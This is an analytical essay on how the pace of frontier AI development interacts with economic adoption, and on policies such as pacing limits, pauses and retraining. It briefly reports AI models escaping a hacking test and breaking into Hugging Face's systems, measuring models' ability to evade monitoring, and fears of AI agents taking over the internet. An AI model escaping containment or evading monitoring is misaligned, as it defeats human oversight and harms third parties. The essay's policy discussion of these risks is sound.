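In the short run, customers and researchers compete for the same chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that uses 19% of its computing power to serve customers and 64% to make its models more capable. If demand doubled and the company couldn't get more chips, serving customers would take 38%. If the extra 19% came from research, research's share would fall to 45%. Wider adoption would then slow the frontier until the extra revenue had paid for more chips.

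A laboratory could try to advance without more chips by improving its algorithms. This is harder if some improvements work only at a large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small training run 10% more efficient but quadruples the efficiency of one 100,000 times larger. Past gains in algorithms would then be partly due to growing computing power, and further gains would slow if that growth stopped. Davidson expects the effect to be small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, which is too short a time for changes in scale to affect the figures much.

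### What a laboratory can't practise

A lab with plenty of money and chips might still lack experience of the work other people do. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automated AI research won't quickly lead to AI that is good at everything, because models get good at what they can practise.

For most jobs, the internet has descriptions of the work but no record of someone doing it. Programming is an exception, since the code is the work. Negotiation is more typical, with plenty of books about it but few full records of what each side knew, tried and got. Reed compares training on descriptions to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Getting models to learn more from each example wouldn't help with jobs that have no examples to learn from.

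Simulations have a similar problem, because someone has to decide what counts as success. Reed points to a programming benchmark on which human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. In business, the right answer may not exist until customers choose, so simulating customers can't show whether real ones will like a product.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A laboratory cut off from the economy could keep raising its models' scores and mistake this for general progress. The gap between METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's tests of models on its own staff's work suggests this danger is real.

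Patel and Han (2026) provide some support for Reed's emphasis on data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, they trained small models with different combinations of methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. But much of that data came from collecting and filtering web pages more cleverly, which automated researchers could do without any new customers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the data has to come from use at work.

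#### Is practice everywhere necessary?

People are a counterexample, because they learn to file tax returns even though evolution never selected them for it. A laboratory might similarly develop a system that learns quickly on the job, which Patel considers the main missing capability, before deploying it. Reed replies that researchers can't judge a learning method without a varied set of real problems. That seems too strong, because they could test it on unfamiliar games, programming languages and scientific data, none of which require wide adoption. Nobody knows whether success on those tests would carry over to work on a sales team.

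One reader replied to Patel's essay that AI doesn't need to learn like a person. Thousands of automated engineers could find out what models do badly, build practice environments and retrain the models. Reed describes a supplier whose engineers each spend about a week building an environment to fix one observed failure. AI might take over this sort of work, which sounds slow for people. The reader concedes that AI still couldn't learn some skills this way, such as winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies of a model into a thousand different wars.

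Even if AI has to learn from real work, it may not need wide adoption. Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal from their first jobs and the next thousand to learn less. If a thousand placements were enough for each of 800 occupations, the developer would need access to many kinds of work but only 800,000 placements, equal to about 0.5% of the jobs in the United States.

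Companies would have to give the AI access. Reed expects firms with records of how they do their work to gain bargaining power, and thinks developers may respond by running businesses themselves, one industry after another. That would be slow and expensive, but a developer with its own accountancy firm wouldn't have to persuade other accountants to adopt its model.

Reed's argument is therefore more about which abilities improve than about whether the frontier can advance. Hammond notes that models can already prove open conjectures in mathematics, where they can practice without customers. More progress of that kind would be vertical acceleration even if the same models stayed mediocre at sales.

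### How the frontier affects adoption

Many AI researchers expect AI capabilities to arrive long before their widespread use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a large survey with median forecasts of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is hard to take literally, since changing the wording of such questions can move the answers by 10 to 15 years and the forecasts date from 2023.

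Better systems should shorten the gap by doing more of the installation themselves. Hammond even expects "company in a box" agents that can set up whole organisations, which would help AI spread through new firms.

None of this happens while developers keep their best models internal. Mowshowitz points out that the recent acceleration is much easier to see when the data include Anthropic's internal models. Adding the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Developers also have safety reasons to hold models back or slow down. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that they must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

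### When it pays to wait

Rapid progress can also lead buyers to wait, as with the bakery's custom system. The economist Nathan Rosenberg made the general argument in *On Technological Expectations* (1976). A firm that seems behind the times may be holding off because it has noticed that a new machine would soon be out of date.

Suppose adopting an AI system costs a firm *C*, mostly for preparing data and reorganising work. Suppose also that this year's system would bring in 0.4*C* a year and next year's 0.8*C*. The table compares the firm's choices over five years, ignoring interest.

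| Choice | Gains | Costs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now and never upgrade | 5 × 0.4*C* = 2*C* | *C* | *C* |
| Wait a year, then adopt | 4 × 0.8*C* = 3.2*C* | *C* | 2.2*C* |
| Adopt now, upgrade for 0.2*C* | 0.4*C* + 3.2*C* = 3.6*C* | 1.2*C* | 2.4*C* |
| Adopt now, pay the full cost again | 0.4*C* + 3.2*C* = 3.6*C* | 2*C* | 1.6*C* |

Waiting is much better than adopting now and being stuck with the old system. But if upgrading is cheap, the firm does best by adopting now and upgrading next year. Waiting and upgrading are equally profitable when the upgrade costs 0.4*C*, which is what the firm would earn in the first year. This threshold doesn't depend on how good next year's system is, because the firm gets that system either way.

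Fast progress therefore delays adoption only if upgrading is expensive. In that case, even a modest improvement is enough to justify waiting. If upgrading costs more than 0.4*C*, the firm should wait for any system that will bring in more than 0.5*C* a year.

A firm can also be tempted to wait again each year. If the yearly gain doubled again to 1.6*C* in the third year, waiting two years would net 3.8*C*, more than waiting one. *Technological Expectations and Adoption of Improved Technology* (Balcer and Lippman, 1984) presents a mathematical model in which a firm buys once its own technology has fallen far enough behind the best available. Expecting faster progress can make the firm wait longer. If progress then stalls, the firm may buy a technology it had earlier turned down, so a slowdown at the frontier could lead some firms to adopt sooner.

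Chatbot subscribers can upgrade with almost no effort because the supplier changes the model for them. Upgrading is much harder for a hospital that has to repeat its safety tests and get new approvals, or for a firm whose agreement with its works council covers only one model. Such a firm has good reason to wait even if it thinks AI is excellent.

AI that installs itself can make waiting the better choice. If next year's system costs only 0.5*C* to adopt, waiting nets 2.7*C*, while adopting now nets 2.6*C* even with a free upgrade. A promise that installation will soon be easy can therefore lead customers to delay. Experience with AI favors adopting early. If a year's experience adds 0.1*C* to each of the next four years' gains, an early start is worth an extra 0.4*C*, and in the original example the firm could pay up to 0.8*C* for the upgrade before waiting became the better choice.

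AI use rose rapidly among large American firms in 2026, which suggests that many of them didn't wait for better AI. But that rise includes firms that only bought a cheap subscription. Firms are more likely to delay expensive projects, such as rebuilding how a bank approves loans, and they can do so for years while their staff use chatbots every day.

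## Should governments slow one and speed up the other?

Governments could try to slow frontier development while helping existing AI spread, and many people who build frontier models want roughly that. Some politicians would rather stop frontier development altogether, and some economists would slow adoption to give workers time to change jobs. Most available policies affect both frontier development and adoption, so it is hard to change one without changing the other.

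### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a site for sharing AI models. The following week, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warn that their employers may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Since competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" this progress.

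By 2 August the statement had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an objection the same day. He thinks preaching AI doom and centralising control is the greater danger.

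The signatories want the ability to slow down later, not a slowdown now. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed, describes a temporary slowdown to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate". On that reading, pacing would limit vertical acceleration without slowing frontier progress below its current rate.

The statement doesn't mention the spread of existing AI, so that half of the position comes from its supporters. Mowshowitz writes that almost everyone who signed wants better chatbots, medicine and science. If firms will need years just to use today's models well, slower development of new models would do the economy little harm for a while.

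In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says developers would use the extra time for safety research. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour that researchers needed to study. Today's models do show such behaviour, so he believes that even an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access employees have, democratic countries would agree on limits for their companies, and the United States would seek an agreement with China. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

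In the second step, rivals who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. Hammond suggests using the Defense Production Act, a US law that can give companies a narrow exemption for such agreements.

#### What would a speed limit measure?

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

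*loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct fragment)*

*perplexity = e^loss*

A model that always gives the correct fragment a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Developers would promise not to go below a set perplexity until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

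Kaplan welcomes the idea of limiting loss but sees three drawbacks, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). The most serious is that loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, where it practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

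Such a limit would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the riskier stage. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for it and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

Kaplan also worries about cheating. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose an honest model has a loss of 2 and a perplexity of 7.4. If one fragment in a thousand contains a Z, and the altered model has a loss of 100 on each of them, its average loss rises to 2.1 and its perplexity to just over 8. The altered model looks about 10% worse by perplexity but is just as useful. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would be good, though not as good as other ways of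 pacing.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that even an honest developer could spend the waiting time inventing better training methods. The frontier might then jump when the limit ended. Kaplan therefore also wants to track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds a measure of how a company divides its computing power. Cheating on all of these measures at once would be harder than cheating on one, but someone outside the company would have to check them.

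#### Who would set the pace?

The main objection to pacing is that the companies asking for it stand to gain from it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but points out that Anthropic is winning it. OpenAI helped shape the wording of the employees' statement, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

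How far this suspicion is justified depends on the type of limit. Suppose the leading developer's best model scores 166 on a capability index and a rival's scores 156. Capping everyone at 166 would let the rival catch up, whereas limiting everyone to five points of improvement a year would keep the rival ten points behind for as long as the limit lasted. A company that wanted to protect its lead would ask for the annual limit, and Amodei's "speed limits" sound more like that than a cap.

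The usual reply is that governments and outside evaluators would be in charge, not the companies. So far the US government has shown little interest in taking charge. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

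Some signatories have doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Sawyer signed anyway, preferring a planned response to a panicked one.

### Stopping now

Senator Bernie Sanders doesn't want to wait for better tools. In an August 2026 letter, reprinted by Mowshowitz, he reminded the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of their promises. OpenAI, for example, had said in 2025 that it would "halt further development" if its models reached a critical level of capability before strong safeguards were in place. Days before the letter, OpenAI had invoked that threshold for a model called Astra and locked it down, but it still intended to release it soon.

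In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to write the pause into law. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill would stop development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. It would also ban superintelligence permanently, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases. The bill defines superintelligence partly as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Courts would have to decide whether that covers a model that proves theorems better than any mathematician but can't run a sales team.

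The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that a laboratory should stop even if the others don't, whereas the case for stopping usually assumes that everyone stops together. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that developers aren't in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. If the danger is great enough, racing is a bad choice even for the winner, and one laboratory's decision to stop makes it easier for the next to do the same.

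Suppose a catastrophe would be 20 times as bad for a laboratory as leaving the race. The laboratory should then stop alone if its own work raises the chance of catastrophe by more than 5 percentage points. If a second laboratory adds the same risk and would follow its example, the threshold falls to 2.5 points. Irving's conclusion therefore depends on how dangerous the work is, as he acknowledges. Mowshowitz didn't yet agree with him, but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

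Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he doesn't want to lose the benefits. Sanders replies that he would "rather be safe than sorry", but a pause in one country isn't safe if another carries on. Amodei also thinks, however, that the United States could keep its lead through a coordinated delay of a year or two. If he is right, it could also keep its lead through a short pause, provided other countries are that far behind.

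The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress, but voters may slow AI by restricting data centres. In the November 2026 midterms, they passed 46 of 47 local and state measures to do so, according to Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

### Governing use and building resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would worry less about how fast the frontier advances. They think most risks arise when people use AI, and that governments should act at that point. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether a shop or a fraudster will send it, but an email provider can scan for fraud and a bank can delay a suspicious payment. These defences work against messages from any model, including one made in a country that ignores American rules.

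Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience. It includes better computer security, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which would be useful even if AI progress turned out to be slow. They also fear that trying to limit powerful AI to a few companies would leave society dependent on those companies never making a mistake.

They also want governments to help good uses of AI spread, and regulation can do that. A US law passed in 2000 gave electronic signatures the same legal force as ink signatures, which removed a reason for businesses to keep using paper.

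The break-in at Hugging Face is the best argument against relying on this approach. It happened during a test inside OpenAI, so a rule about how hospitals or banks use AI wouldn't have applied. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the failures were poor containment and monitoring, which OpenAI can fix without slowing its research, and that seems right for this incident. But Amodei fears that a similar group of AI agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, and defences have to be ready before an attack. Hospitals and water companies take years to replace old software, so resilience is a much better plan if the danger is further away than he fears.

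### Spreading AI for national advantage

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries overtake their rivals by spreading a general-purpose technology (one that most industries can use) through the whole economy, rather than by dominating the industry that invents it. Governments often describe AI as a race to build the best model, which Ding thinks is the wrong race to focus on.

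One of Ding's main cases is the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany was ahead in chemicals, then one of the most advanced industries, but American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many kinds of manufacturing. Ding credits this spread more to a broad supply of ordinary mechanical engineers than to a few brilliant scientists. Japan later led in parts of the electronics industry without overtaking the United States, which made wider use of computers. Ding therefore recommends training large numbers of people to apply AI, including at colleges far from the research frontier.

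A country can gain more from a weaker model if it uses the model for more of its work. If the best model saves 50% of the time on 10% of a country's work, the country saves 5% of its working time. A rival whose model saves 40% of the time on 25% of its work saves 10%.

Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher at the libertarian Cato Institute, also wants the United States to put diffusion first. This fits Cato's general preference for less regulation, but Ding's version calls for an active government that pays for training.

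None of Ding's historical technologies could research improvements to itself without people, although engineers have long used computers to design better ones. If automated AI research gives one country a lead that keeps growing, its rival's well-trained workforce may not matter for long. Supporters of Ding's view can answer that a superb model earns a country little until its firms use it. This argument is much weaker for hacking than for economic strength, because a small team with the best model could do great damage even if no one else in the country used AI.

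### Giving workers time to adjust

Fast diffusion may benefit a country and still hurt many of its workers. In *Too fast to adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) asks what happens if the same amount of automation arrives sooner.

The model uses the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% on the slow path, where *r* is 0.3, and 4.4 years on the fast path, where *r* is 1. The illustrative curve for AI in American firms, at 8.7 years, lies between the two. On both paths, AI eventually does 35% of the work that people do now. It has already taken over a tenth of that share at the start, so the remaining automation displaces workers equal to 31.5% of the workforce. At its peak, the slow path displaces 2.6% of the workforce a year and the fast path 8.75%.

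Displaced workers then have to retrain, and there are only so many teachers and places:

*workers retrained per year = Z × (1 − e^(−1.26 × U/Z))*

*U* is the number of people waiting and *Z* is the most people the system can handle in a year. The 1.26 comes from records of a federal training programme, and means that someone who faces no queue takes about nine and a half months on average. In the main scenario, *Z* is 2.625% of the workforce. The table shows how the queue slows everyone down, assuming it stays the same length and nobody gives up.

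| People waiting, as a share of the workforce | Retrained per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 1 year |
| 5% | 2.4% | 2.1 years |
| 10% | 2.6% | 3.8 years |

As the wait grows, more people give up and retire early or claim disability benefits. Those who finish retraining all look for new jobs at about the same time, which lowers wages in those jobs and makes retraining less attractive. On the slow path, 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good, compared with 26% on the fast path. As a share of the whole workforce, that is a rise from about 2.5% to about 8%.

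Faster adoption also brings productivity gains sooner, so Levy Yeyati calculates how large those gains must be to make up for the losses. Full adoption would have to raise output per worker by 12.0% for total output to break even. The threshold for welfare is lower, at 7.2%, because people who stop working get some value from their free time, which Levy Yeyati puts at 58% of what they would have earned. Of three outside estimates of the gain (1.4%, 4.1% and 9.4%), only the highest exceeds the welfare threshold, and none reaches the output threshold.

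Displacing one extra worker at the peak of the slow path costs the other people in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. Five years later, the cost is 0.46 years. Employers have no reason to take this full cost into account, so they will tend to automate too early.

#### How much depends on the assumptions?

Retraining capacity matters a great deal, but nobody has measured it. Levy Yeyati's main scenario sets it equal to peak demand on the slow path, which guarantees that the fast path will exceed it. With twice the capacity, the welfare threshold falls from 7.2% to 3.4%. The model therefore supports expanding training as much as slowing adoption. But the main scenario already assumes capacity for roughly four million American workers a year, while the federal programme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, so most people would have to return to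 work by other means.

The comparison with outside estimates is also loose, because those studies don't estimate the gains from automating 35% of all work. In the early experiments that Acemoglu used, AI saved 27% of labour costs. The same saving on the remaining 31.5% of work would raise output per worker by very roughly 8.5%, which is above the welfare threshold but below the output threshold. If AI eventually automates only 25% of work, the welfare threshold drops to 3.8%.

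Adoption doesn't always displace workers, since most American firms that use AI use it mainly to help their existing staff. Levy Yeyati's result applies to the part of adoption that replaces people. A government would have to identify that part before it could slow it.

#### When harm is uncertain and hard to undo

Acemoglu and the economist Todd Lensman give a different reason for gradual adoption in "Regulating Transformative Technologies", a 2024 paper. Society learns only over time how harmful a new technology will be. If an industry can't easily go back after adopting it, waiting to learn more has value.

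Suppose adopting AI in an industry this year rather than next would gain $10 million, but would cause $100 million of irreversible damage if AI proved harmful there. Waiting is better if the chance of harm is above 10%. If the industry could reverse course after losing only $20 million, waiting would be better only if that chance were above 50%.

They find that when the damage grows along with the technology's productivity, faster progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly. In the example, a rapidly improving system might do $200 million of damage by the time anyone noticed the problem, while this year's gain from adopting it would still be $10 million. The threshold for waiting then falls from 10% to 5%. Vertical acceleration would call for slower horizontal progress, whereas most firms would see a better model as a reason to adopt faster.

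Waiting doesn't reveal harms that appear only after many people start using a system, as happened with Waymo's cars and closed lanes. Acemoglu and Lensman's approach allows for different speeds in different industries, so a government could let AI spread freely where mistakes do little harm and learn from that. But it would learn little about the risks of AI in a power station from seeing AI used to make marketing slides.

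### Can governments steer the two separately?

The table gives each policy's likely effect on frontier capabilities and on the spread of AI. The direction of each effect is a judgement rather than a measurement.

| Policy | Frontier | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Slows it | Could go either way |
| Holding back finished models | Little direct effect | Slows it |
| Releasing models for anyone to download | Helps developers who are behind | Speeds it up |
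| Export controls on chips | Slows it in the target country | Slows it there too |
| Restrictions on data centres | Slows it | Slows it |
| Government purchases of AI | Speeds it up a little | Speeds it up |
| Training subsidies for workers | Almost no effect | Speeds it up |
| Clear rules on who pays for mistakes | Little effect | Usually speeds it up |
| Heavy liability for developers | Slows it | Slows risky uses |
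| Stronger bargaining rights | Almost no effect | Could go either way |

**Limits on training** come closest to what supporters of pacing want. At first, they could help existing AI spread by freeing chips to serve customers. If Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company had to halve its research and used the freed chips to serve customers, the share of its computing power serving them would rise from 19% to 51%. Firms that were waiting for a better model would also have less reason to wait. In the longer run, investors might build fewer data centres, and products would improve more slowly. That would matter most if Patel is right that missing capability is what holds adoption back.

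Restricting releases can slow the spread of AI while capabilities keep advancing. This happens if a government forbids the sale of a powerful model but lets its developer keep using it for AI research. The Sanders bill avoids this by pausing development as well as requiring approval for deployment, but the approval process could delay useful products after the pause ends.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, lets anyone run it and rivals learn from it. Willison describes an open letter in favour of publishing weights that appeared shortly before *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic didn't sign the letter and stressed the risk of people misusing such models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, though it said it had never called for a ban on them.

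**Chip controls** can't separate the two directions well, because a country needs chips both to train AI and to run it. Amodei wants to keep American export controls as part of his plan to manage how fast the frontier advances. The controls may slow Chinese laboratories, but they also leave Chinese hospitals and factories with less computing power. Running a small, older model takes far fewer chips than training a new one, so the controls probably affect frontier development more than adoption.

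**Procurement and training subsidies** mainly help AI spread. Some of the money reaches developers, who can spend it on advancing the frontier, but the effect is modest unless revenue rises a lot. If computing power triples every year and wider use lets developers buy 10% more of it, the frontier moves forward by about a month. Doubling their computing power would move it forward by about seven and a half months. A government could therefore pay to teach many people in schools and small firms to use AI without much effect on the frontier. Training displaced workers for other jobs would also shorten Levy Yeyati's queue, so the same budget could make fast adoption less harmful.

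**The effect of liability rules** depends on who pays and for what. If the law specifies whether a bank, its customer or the developer must cover an AI agent's mistakes, insurers can price the risk and stalled projects can restart. But making developers pay for all damage could stop them from selling to hospitals. A narrower rule would make developers pay for damage their models cause during training and testing. That rule would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It would give developers a reason to slow down when they can't contain a model, without adding costs for firms that use existing chatbots.

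**Bargaining rights** have no clear effect on the speed of adoption, since unions have both delayed machines and helped to introduce them. They do give workers more influence over who bears the losses. They would have little effect on how fast frontier capabilities advance, except at the AI companies themselves. Many of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* would be hard for their employers to replace, and if they bargained together over how fast to train new models, they might be able to influence the pace without waiting for Congress.
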